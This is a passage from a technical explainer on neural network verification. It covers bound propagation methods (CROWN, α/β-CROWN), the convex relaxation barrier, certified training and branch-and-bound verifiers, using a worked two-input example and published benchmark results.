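The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals because they keep only the ranges, not the formulas. The minimum is at $x_1 = \varepsilon$, so the margin is at least $1.2 - 3\varepsilon$, which proves safety up to $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

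If CROWN had computed a number for each ReLU first and then added the numbers, it would have found the same 1.2 − 4ε as IBP. Going back to the inputs for every neuron takes more time than IBP, and that time grows with the square of the number of layers, but it is still fast compared with exact methods. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Their certified radii were up to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that forces the two lines to be parallel. CROWN also handles curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, which it bounds with chords and tangents.

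Parallel lines correspond to a shape called a zonotope, which consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. The verifier DeepZ propagates the zonotope through the network and adds one new coefficient for every unstable ReLU. In the two-input network, the first ReLU becomes $z_1/2 + \varepsilon/2 + (\varepsilon/2)\eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is the new coefficient, and the second has the same form. Because both expressions are written in terms of the original inputs, $x_2$ cancels again, and the bound is also 1.2 − 3ε.

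These derivations assume exact arithmetic. DeepPoly and DeepZ account for floating-point rounding in their own calculations, so that rounding errors don't make a slightly negative bound come out positive and produce a false proof.

### Tuning the lower line

Choosing the smallest area is reasonable for one neuron, but it may not give the best bound on the margin. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced the method now called α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so every bound found during the ascent is sound, and the tool can stop at any time and keep the best one.

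A margin with one input and one ReLU shows the effect. Take

$$m(x) = 0.2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac12 x, \qquad -1 \leq x \leq 2,$$

whose true minimum is 0.2, at $x = 0$. The ReLU has a positive weight, so its lower line matters, and the bound is the minimum of $0.2 + (\alpha - \tfrac12)x$. IBP gives −0.8.

| Slope of the lower line | How the tool chose it | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
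| 1 | Smallest area (CROWN, DeepPoly) | −0.3 |
| 2/3 | Parallel to the upper line (DeepZ) | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | One gradient step of 0.25, starting from 1 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | Two such steps | 0.2 |

CROWN's usual choice fails to give a proof here, but two steps of tuning give the exact answer. DeepZ's parallel line is also enough for a proof, although CROWN usually gives better bounds than methods with parallel lines.

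Tuning the slopes of the lower lines doesn't help in the two-input network. The bound, $1.2 - 2\varepsilon - x_1$, depends only on the upper lines, so its gradient with respect to both slopes is zero. The upper lines are already as low as they can be, so α-CROWN also certifies robustness only up to ε = 0.4.

In a large network, most bounds use some lower lines, so tuning them matters more. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026, uses gradient ascent to tune the limits of the hidden layers together with the final bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies it beyond classifiers, to functions that combine a neural controller with a model of the machine it steers, for example to prove that the system is stable.

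### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues asked in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* how much a better choice of lines could achieve. They replaced each unstable ReLU by the smallest convex set that contains its graph. This is a triangle, in which the output $a$ satisfies

$$a \geq 0, \qquad a \geq z, \qquad a \leq \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l).$$

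Together with the equations for the linear layers, these conditions form a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the margin. The program uses both lower lines for each ReLU, whereas CROWN uses only one. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its own input $z$, can prove a higher lower bound than this program gives with the tightest limits $l$ and $u$ that such methods can find. This restriction is called the convex relaxation barrier.

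Several verifiers instead solve the dual problem, in which each constraint gets a multiplier and any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound. Salman and his co-authors proved that this doesn't get past the barrier either, because the best dual bound equals the value of the relaxed program, even if the dual starts from the original ReLUs instead of the triangles. The result also holds for other common activation functions, including the sigmoid, and for max pooling over non-overlapping windows.

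In the two-input network at ε = 0.5, the program's minimum is at (0.5, 0), where both ReLUs receive 0.5. The triangle allows each to output up to 0.75, which gives a margin of −0.3. The real ReLUs output 0.5 each, so the real margin at this point is 0.2. For general ε, the program's lower bound on the margin is $1.2 - 3\varepsilon$, the same as CROWN's, so it also cannot certify a radius above 0.4.

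To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, the researchers solved the program exactly. They computed the bounds of every hidden neuron with separate linear programs, about 100 million in total. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines. The researchers compared the results with a fast method by Wong and Kolter, which chooses one lower line per ReLU, and with an exact solver limited to an hour per problem. The table converts some of their MNIST results from error rates to accuracies. All three networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

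| Training and ε | Unaltered images | Under PGD attack | Exact solver | Linear program | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 97.95% | 79.63% | 51.33% to 79.57% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| On PGD examples, 0.1 | 96.67% | 84.14% | 65.63% to 83.75% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| For provable bounds, 0.1 | 95.91% | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

The exact solver ran out of time on some images for the first two networks, so it gives only a range for their robust accuracy. On the network trained on PGD examples, it still proved robustness for at least 27 percentage points more of the images than the linear program did. The linear program improved on the fast method by only about 10 points, so most of the gap between the fast method and the exact solver comes from the triangles, not from the fast method's shortcuts. On the third network, all the methods nearly agree. These networks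 are tiny by current standards, but nobody can solve so many linear programs for each image on a large one.

The barrier is also higher than many linear-program verifiers reach in practice, because they compute the hidden layers' limits only once, with a method that takes less computation. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended α-CROWN to problems in which some ReLUs are fixed as active or inactive. It found that also tuning the hidden layers' limits generally gave better bounds than typical linear-program verifiers produce.

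### Getting past the barrier

The barrier assumes that a method sees only the single number $z$ that enters each ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) drops this assumption and bounds the ReLU as a function of all the inputs to the linear layer before it. In the two-input network, $x_1$ is at most ε and $x_2$ is at least −ε, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \leq \varepsilon + x_2.$$

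Similarly, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \leq \varepsilon - x_2$. The two right-hand sides sum to $2\varepsilon$, so the margin is at least $1.2 - 2\varepsilon$. This bound is exact and proves robustness for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.6. The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so the method searches for ones that improve the current bound and adds only those. On networks from a standard test collection, its fast version did better than any method limited by the barrier could.

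Multi-neuron constraints link the outputs of several ReLUs. For the two-input network, a suitable one is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \leq x_1 + \varepsilon.$$

The inequality holds at all four corners of the square, and its left side is convex, so it holds everywhere in the square. It too gives the exact bound. But a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and a group of $k$ ReLUs has up to $2^k$ combinations of active and inactive states, so a tool can use such constraints only for small, well-chosen groups. As Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that can involve several neurons.

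Semidefinite programs capture relations between all neurons in a layer at once. They describe a ReLU by the conditions $a \geq 0$, $a \geq z$ and $a(a - z) = 0$, then replace every number by a vector and every product by a dot product. For the two-input network, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the ReLU outputs, $s$ their sum and $d$ their difference. Adding the two product conditions gives

$$\frac{\|s\|^2 + \|d\|^2}{2} = x_1 \cdot s + x_2 \cdot d \;\leq\; \varepsilon\,(\|s\| + \|d\|),$$

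because the vectors for $x_1$ and $x_2$ have length at most ε. The largest possible length of $s$ is then $(1 + \sqrt2)\varepsilon$, so the margin is at least about $1.2 - 2.41\varepsilon$.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proves ε up to |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.2 − 4ε | 0.3 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ, α-CROWN | 1.2 − 3ε | 0.4 |
| Linear program with triangles | 1.2 − 3ε | 0.4 |
| Semidefinite program | 1.2 − 2.41ε | 0.497 |
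| Bounds over all inputs of a neuron, or over both neurons | 1.2 − 2ε | 0.6 |

The ranking of these methods depends on the network. Salman and colleagues note that the triangles can give a tighter bound than the semidefinite program, for example when a layer has only one neuron. Semidefinite programs also take a lot of computation, because the matrix of dot products has a row and a column for every neuron. For 10,000 neurons, it has 100 million entries. Wang and colleagues combined tuned linear bounds with splitting, which handles the active and inactive cases of a ReLU separately. They proved more images robust than semidefinite programming did, in about a thousandth of the time.

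### Depth and unstable neurons

Each unstable neuron can add an error to the bound. The upper line is furthest above the ReLU at $z = 0$, where the gap is $u|l|/(u - l)$. At the point (ε, 0) of the two-input network, each line is ε/2 too high, and the two errors add up to ε, the difference between the true $1.2 - 2\varepsilon$ and CROWN's $1.2 - 3\varepsilon$. A larger network may have thousands of these errors, each multiplied by the weights between the neuron and the output.

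Errors in early layers also increase the errors in later layers. Suppose a neuron's input actually lies between 0.1 and 1, so its ReLU is always active and needs no approximation. If loose bounds from earlier layers put the range at −0.4 to 1.5, the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable. At an input of 0.1, the upper line then allows an output of 0.39, although the true output is 0.1. This error widens the ranges in the next layer, where more neurons become unstable and their triangles grow. A larger ε widens the ranges from the first layer on, so a verifier may prove nearly every image robust at one radius and almost none at a slightly larger one.

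Salman and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. They compared the radius proved by the linear program with the distance at which PGD found a counterexample. For MNIST networks trained on PGD examples, with 100 neurons per layer, the median gap was 33% of the PGD distance with two hidden layers and 64% with nine. The gap rose from 46% to 57% for ordinary training, and only from 21% to 26% for training aimed at provable bounds. Each median is from ten images, and part of the increase may be because PGD works less well on deeper networks.

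### Training for provable bounds

Two networks can have the same minimal distortion and still differ in how easy they are to verify. The margin

$$1.2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$$

becomes negative once $x_1$ exceeds 0.6, so $r^*$ is 0.6 for the original input (0, 0), just as in the two-input network. But here even intervals give the exact bound, $1.2 - 2\varepsilon$. The price is that this network cannot react to $x_2$ at all, which would make it less accurate if $x_2$ carried useful information.

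Certified training steers a network towards weights of this kind by putting the bound into the training loss. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the unaltered input, $L_{\text{clean}}$. The verified loss $L_{\text{ver}}$ uses the proven lower limits on the margins instead, so it is at least as high as the loss on any allowed perturbation. Lowering it pushes the weights towards values for which the bounds are both high and tight. The main methods differ in how they combine the losses:

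- **IBP training** computes $L_{\text{ver}}$ with intervals and minimises $\kappa L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)L_{\text{ver}}$. Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowers κ and raises the radius, because starting with the full radius makes training unstable.
- **CROWN-IBP** uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output, and usually shifts towards plain intervals as training goes on.
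- **SABR** uses PGD to find a damaging input and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it.
- **MTL-IBP** minimises $w L_{\text{ver}} + (1 - w)L_{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on an input found by PGD.

$L_{\text{adv}}$ can be too low, since PGD may miss the worst input, while $L_{\text{ver}}$ can be too high. MTL-IBP therefore uses a weighted average of the two, which may come closer to the true worst case. Neither this average nor SABR's loss is a guaranteed bound, but neither needs to be, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

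All four methods rely on intervals, the loosest bounds in this section, but interval-based methods for training currently give the best certified accuracy. Training can adapt the weights to the bound, so a bound that is very loose on an ordinary network may become fairly tight on a network trained with it.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared these methods on a seven-layer convolutional network. Earlier papers usually reported one setting per method, which makes comparisons unreliable because every method can trade accuracy on unaltered images for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search with 300 trials per method and data set, and kept all settings for which neither accuracy could rise without lowering the other. The table compares some of their CIFAR-10 results with those of CTBench, a 2025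 benchmark that had already tuned the methods systematically. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy.

| Method | 2/255, CTBench | 2/255, new search | 8/255, CTBench | 8/255, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
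| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

At 2/255, the newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, beat IBP by more than 8 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, that advantage disappears. IBP dates from 2018, but with careful tuning it matches MTL-IBP's certified accuracy, though its accuracy on unaltered images is a few points lower. Much of the apparent progress at this radius therefore came from better tuning. The same pattern appears on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where IBP reaches 94.00% and MTL-IBP 93.73%.

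On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the search made a larger difference. At ε = 1/255, it raised MTL-IBP's accuracy on unaltered images from 35.97% to 39.75% and its certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%. SABR was more accurate than MTL-IBP on unaltered images but had lower certified accuracy.

All these figures are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test set, as is common, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they instead chose settings using held-out training data, the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 were worse for every method, and those at 8/255 were worse in almost every case. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images left to train on, but the published figures should still not be read as estimates of performance on new images.

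The main obstacle to using certified training is lower accuracy on unaltered images. An engineer who wants a proof at 8/255 currently has to accept a network that classifies only 51% to 56% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. RobustBench's leader at that radius classifies about 94% correctly, but its robustness is unproven. It is also a far larger network, so the training method doesn't explain the whole difference in accuracy.

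Even on certifiably trained networks, bound propagation alone leaves some images undecided. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image to get the certified accuracies in the table's "new search" columns. They recommend that future work aim for networks that can be verified by methods that need little compute, instead of certifying a few more images with longer verification runs.

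## Getting an exact answer with branch and bound

At ε = 0.5 the two-input network is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.2. But CROWN and the linear program with triangles prove only that the margin is at least −0.3, so both return "unknown". A complete verifier can settle such cases by splitting the problem at an unstable ReLU. In each half, that ReLU's input has a fixed sign, so the verifier no longer has to approximate the ReLU.

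Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is zero or higher, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one for each sign of its input.
3. Bound the margin in each subproblem, and discard every subproblem whose bound is zero or higher.
4. Split the remaining subproblems in the same way until none is left or one of them yields a counterexample.

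For the two-input network at ε = 0.5, the search needs two splits.

| Subproblem | Linear lower bound on the margin | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.2 − x₁ | −0.3 | Split on x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.7 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 0.7 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.3 | Split on x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 1.2 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.2 − 2x₁ | 0.2 | Proved |

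The first split removes the approximation for one ReLU, which is enough to prove the negative side. On the positive side, the minimum is at (0.5, 0.5). The second ReLU outputs 0 there, but its upper line allows 0.5, which causes the whole error. The second split removes this error. The three proved subproblems, called the leaves of the search tree, cover the whole square, so the proof is complete.

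When both ReLUs are fixed, the bound equals the margin, so any point where it is negative is a real counterexample. At ε = 0.7, the last subproblem has a minimum of −0.2, reached for instance at (0.7, 0).

### Why the number of cases can explode

With $n$ unstable neurons, the search has $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive states to cover, and in the worst case it visits all of them. The search then stops, because the network is linear in every leaf and the bounds are exact. The two-input network has four combinations but needed only three leaves, because the proof for $x_1 + x_2 \leq 0$ covered two of them.

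Savings of this size don't prevent exponential growth. Suppose that a network contains $k$ copies of the two ReLUs, each with its own pair of inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, and has the margin

$$g = 0.2 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i + v_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i - v_i)\big).$$

For $k = 1$ this is the running example. The smallest margin is 0.2 for every $k$, but each pair that the search hasn't settled lowers the bound by 0.5. A single unsettled pair therefore makes the bound negative, so every leaf has to settle all $k$ pairs. Each pair takes three leaves, as before, so the whole tree has $3^k$ leaves, which is 59,049 for 20 neurons and about 4 × 10⁷¹ for 300.

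However, many combinations may be impossible. If a network has two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along a straight line, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions. Nearly all of the $2^{300}$ combinations then match no input, and a verifier saves a great deal of work if it rules them out early.

### Splitting only when repairs fail

Complete verifiers differ mainly in when they split and how they bound the subproblems. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built as a satisfiability solver, delays splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and gives every ReLU two separate variables, an input $z$ and an output $a$. The two values may not match at first, so Reluplex repairs one mismatched ReLU at a time. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

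A simplified run on the two-input network at ε = 0.7 looks for an input with a margin of −0.1 or less:

1. The values $x = (0, 0)$, $a_1 = 1.3$ and $a_2 = 0$ give a margin of −0.1 and meet all the linear constraints. But $z_1$ is 0, so $a_1$ should be 0 too.
2. Raising $z_1$ to 1.3 repairs the first ReLU. This requires $x_1 + x_2 = 1.3$, for example $x = (0.7, 0.6)$. Now $z_2$ is 0.1 while $a_2$ is still 0.
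3. Raising $a_2$ to 0.1 repairs the second ReLU. The margin is −0.2 and everything matches, so (0.7, 0.6) is a counterexample.

The search never had to split. At ε = 0.5 no sequence of repairs can succeed, so Reluplex has to split into the same three cases as in the table above.

Reluplex also tightens the limits on its variables as it runs, which can fix more ReLUs as active or inactive. Katz and his co-authors often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the rest. When the limits contradict each other, the solver identifies the split that caused the contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth together instead of trying the alternatives to each.

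General-purpose solvers did far worse than Reluplex on these networks. The researchers gave five of them eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three, two others solved two each, and the last two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Marabou began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduced NeuralSAT, a verifier that combines bounds on the network with clause learning. If the solver finds that no counterexample has neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive, it records this as a clause and skips every later case with that combination. With 20 unstable neurons, this clause rules out a quarter of all activation patterns.

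### One binary variable per neuron

An evaluator can also hand the whole problem to a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent an unstable ReLU with input $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ and output $a$ by

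$$a \geq 0, \qquad a \geq z, \qquad a \leq u\,d, \qquad a \leq z - l\,(1 - d), \qquad d \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The third constraint forces $a$ down to 0 if $d = 0$, and the fourth forces $a$ down to $z$ if $d = 1$, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. The solver first lets $d$ take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then describe the triangle from the previous section, so the solver starts from the same bound of −0.3 in the running example. It then branches on the binary variables and finds the true minimum of 0.2. With the distance to the original input as the objective and misclassification as a constraint, the solver finds $r^* = 0.6$ directly.

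Stable ReLUs need no binary variable, so computing tight limits $l$ and $u$ beforehand reduces the number of binary variables. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and use slower linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. On one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, but 4,598 seconds when they replaced $l$ and $u$ with a symmetric range from $-M$ to $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $|l|$ and $u$.

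The table shows their results for five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, with error rates converted to accuracies. A range means the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, mean | Wrong classes ruled out early, mean | Time per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, for provable bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46 s | 97.26% to 97.27% |
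| Small convolutional, for provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 s | 95.62% |
| Small convolutional, on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 s | 92.79% to 95.79% |
| Two hidden layers, on PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 9 | 3.7 s | 90.26% |
| One hidden layer, with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 312 s | 69.19% to 85.64% |

Neither the total number of ReLUs nor the number of unstable neurons determines the time. The two small convolutional networks have the same design, but the one trained on PGD examples has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and takes almost 40 times as long. The first and last networks have about 300 unstable neurons each, but the last is much harder, partly because the initial bounds rule out none of its wrong classes.

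An exact solver can also measure how much an attack misses. On a network trained for provable bounds at ε = 0.4, accuracy under PGD was 60.78%, while the true robust accuracy was 51.02%. PGD missed counterexamples for almost a tenth of the test images, even though the network was not designed to resist gradient-based attacks.

The largest network in these experiments was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. The solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of images, so a network of this size can be verifiable. But this network classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly, so the result doesn't show that a useful network of this size can be verified.

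### Split conditions as multipliers

A MIP solver typically solves a linear program for every subproblem on an ordinary processor. Wang and colleagues replaced these linear programs with bound propagation, which runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and can bound many subproblems at once. Plain CROWN isn't suited to bounding subproblems because it minimises over the whole ball without applying the condition that defines the subproblem.

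The one-input margin from the previous section shows the problem:

$$m(x) = 0.2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac12 x, \qquad -1 \leq x \leq 2.$$

The margin's true minimum is 0.2. For $x \geq 0$ the margin is $0.2 + x/2$, but CROWN would minimise this over the whole interval and get −0.3 at $x = -1$, which is outside the subproblem. For $x \leq 0$ the margin is $0.2 - x/2$, and CROWN would get −0.8 at $x = 2$, also outside the subproblem. CROWN would therefore fail to prove either half, even though every ReLU is fixed.

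β-CROWN adds the missing condition to the bound with a multiplier $\beta \geq 0$. For a split condition $z \geq 0$ and a linear lower bound $h(x)$ on the margin, it uses

$$\min_{x \in B,\; z(x) \geq 0} h(x) \;\geq\; \max_{\beta \geq 0}\; \min_{x \in B}\, \big(h(x) - \beta z(x)\big).$$

Inside the subproblem $z$ is not negative, so subtracting $\beta z$ can only lower the value, and the bound is valid for every β ≥ 0. For the condition $z \leq 0$, the method adds $\beta z$ instead. In the example, β = ½ cancels the slope in both halves, and both bounds become 0.2, the exact minimum. (The two-input network doesn't need the multipliers at ε = 0.5, because the minima in its table already hold over the whole square.)

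A verifier can also use the multipliers to detect impossible combinations of splits. Suppose one split requires $x \geq 0$ and another requires $x + 0.5 \leq 0$. Using the same multiplier β for both adds $-\beta x + \beta(x + 0.5) = 0.5\beta$ to the bound, which rises without limit as β grows. This shows that the subproblem is empty. Wang and his co-authors prove that branch and bound is complete with β-CROWN, whereas with plain CROWN it is complete only if a linear-program solver checks for empty subproblems.

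In a full network, each split has its own multiplier, which CROWN includes when it works back through the split neuron's layer. The tool improves the multipliers and the slopes α together with a few steps of gradient ascent. If the hidden layers' limits are held fixed, the best possible result equals that of the linear program with the split conditions, though the ascent may stop before reaching it.

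Wang and colleagues tested the method on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties for each network and a one-hour limit. The table compares the results for the Base network with those of an older verifier that solves linear programs. The older verifier's results are the ones its developers reported. The last two columns show averages per property.

| Bounds and branching rule | Unsolved after one hour | Subproblems | Time |
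|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 36% | 1,021 | 2,368 s |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 6% | 509,609 | 226 s |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 3% | 208,018 | 118 s |

With the same branching rule, β-CROWN handled about 5,000 times as many subproblems per second. Its tree was larger, but this hardly mattered at that speed. The hardware differed, so the ratio doesn't measure the algorithm alone.

Splitting also proves far more images robust than a single round of bound propagation does. For an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, CROWN proved 16.0% of 1,000 images robust. PRIMA, a method with multi-neuron constraints, proved 51.0%, and β-CROWN with splitting proved 69.9%. For this small network, the β-CROWN run also used a MIP solver to tighten the hidden layers' limits before branching. Attacks showed that no method could prove more than 84.2%. If the search stops early, the smallest bound among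 the open subproblems is still a valid lower bound on the margin.

### Choosing the split

Splitting on a neuron that doesn't affect the bound creates two subproblems, each as hard as the original. Ten such splits in a row multiply the remaining work by 1,024. The choice of neuron therefore greatly affects the size of the tree, although it can't make the answer wrong.

Testing a split on every neuron would be too slow in a large network. BaBSR, a common rule, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would raise the bound, then picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's top few candidates, computes the bounds after each split, and chooses the best one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, FSB cut the average number of subproblems by 59% on the Base network, 46% on the Wide network and 80% on the Deep network. On the Deep network, however,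 the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. Testing the candidates takes time, and a tree of 200 subproblems is already small for a GPU.

### Cutting planes

The extra linear constraints called cutting planes remove impossible values from a relaxation without removing any real ones. In the network with $k$ pairs of ReLUs, one suitable constraint per pair is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i + v_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i - v_i) \leq u_i + 0.5.$$

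This is the multi-neuron constraint from the previous section at ε = 0.5. With all $k$ such constraints, the first bound is exactly 0.2, so the search finishes without splitting rather than producing $3^k$ leaves. Real networks are harder because the verifier first has to find useful constraints among a huge number of candidates.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) presents GCP-CROWN, which extends β-CROWN from split conditions to arbitrary cutting planes. GCP-CROWN takes the cuts from a general MIP solver and uses them in bound propagation on the GPU. According to the paper, the solver doesn't exploit the structure of a neural network, so better or faster cuts may exist.

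BICCOS, introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives its cuts from subproblems that the search has already verified. Suppose that the search has proved the case with neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. In terms of the binary variables from the MIP formulation, no counterexample has $d_3 = 1$ and $d_7 = 0$, so the verifier can add

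$$d_3 \leq d_7$$

to every open subproblem. This is the same information as a learned clause in a satisfiability solver, but as a linear inequality it can also tighten bounds where neither neuron has been split. BICCOS works on benchmarks that were too large for earlier methods with cutting planes.

### Clipping the search region

A bound that is too low to prove the property over the whole region usually still proves it over part of the region. The first bound for the two-input network, $0.2 - x_1$, is non-negative wherever $x_1 \leq 0.2$, which is 70% of the square. Ordinary branch and bound keeps only the bound's minimum, −0.3, and discards the information about which part is already proved.

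Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use it to shrink the region. In the running example, this is enough for a proof without any splits:

1. The remaining part has $x_1$ between 0.2 and 0.5. The inputs to both ReLUs now lie between −0.3 and 1, so the upper lines are tighter and the margin is at least −0.03.
2. The new linear bound is non-negative for $x_1 \leq 0.48$, which leaves only a strip of width 0.02.
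3. On that strip, the margin is at least 0.18, so the network is robust.

This version, called relaxed clipping, keeps the region a box and uses a simple formula to calculate the new limit of every input for each constraint. It then calculates the limits of the hidden neurons from stored linear bounds instead of propagating through the whole network again. In one example from the paper, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem instead of 10.

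A box describes some regions poorly, though. The condition $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$ cuts the square in half along a diagonal, but the smallest box around that half is still the whole square. Complete clipping therefore uses the condition directly to tighten the limits of individual neurons. For example, $2x_1 + x_2 + 0.6$ can fall to −0.9 on the square but only to 0.1 in this half, so a ReLU that takes it as input is no longer unstable.

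Finding such a limit under a single condition means optimizing one multiplier, however many inputs there are. The best multiplier lies at a point where a coefficient becomes zero, so the tool sorts these points and picks the right one. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues report that this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds with only ten iterations and produced similarly accurate bounds. On large networks, the tool still has to restrict complete clipping to the neurons that seem most important.

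The researchers added both versions to α,β-CROWN and counted subproblems on three VNN-COMP benchmarks whose networks have few inputs. On these benchmarks, the search splits the input ranges instead of the neurons. ACAS Xu is the set of aircraft networks on which Katz and his co-authors tested Reluplex, lsnc concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks for computer systems such as databases. The relaxed version here clips each half separately after a split. Times are totals over the verified instances.

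| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 in 281 s | 2,557,715 in 150 s | 1,533,068 in 169 s |
| lsnc | 142,293,985 in 115 s | 66,412,652 in 98 s | 5,334,421 in 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4,440,252 in 1,581 s | 2,300,894 in 1,166 s | 2,141,288 in 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 79%, 96% and 52%, but it did not reduce the running time as much. On nn4sys, complete clipping took almost twice as long as no clipping because the extra work per subproblem outweighed the time saved by having fewer of them. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on all three benchmarks. The number of verified instances rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two.

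Some harder problems were solved only with clipping. One task was to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN didn't finish within three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with an even larger range, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and almost 1.5 billion subproblems.

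### From ACAS Xu to image networks

ACAS Xu shows how far complete verification has come since 2017. Each of its 45 networks has 300 ReLUs and uses five inputs, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, to recommend whether and how sharply to turn. In the original experiments, Reluplex took from about one second to more than two days per query. It needed over five hours to prove that one network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The longest successful proof took 50 hours and 548,496 splits. Five queries reached the time limit, including one about whether a network could ever advise a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height.

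VNN-COMP 2026 used the same 45 networks and ten properties. Ladner and colleagues list 186 instances with a total time budget of six hours, an average of about 116 seconds each. In the 2025 experiments with relaxed clipping, α,β-CROWN took about one second per verified instance. Some of the speedup over Reluplex comes from GPUs, but better bounds and smaller search trees also contributed.

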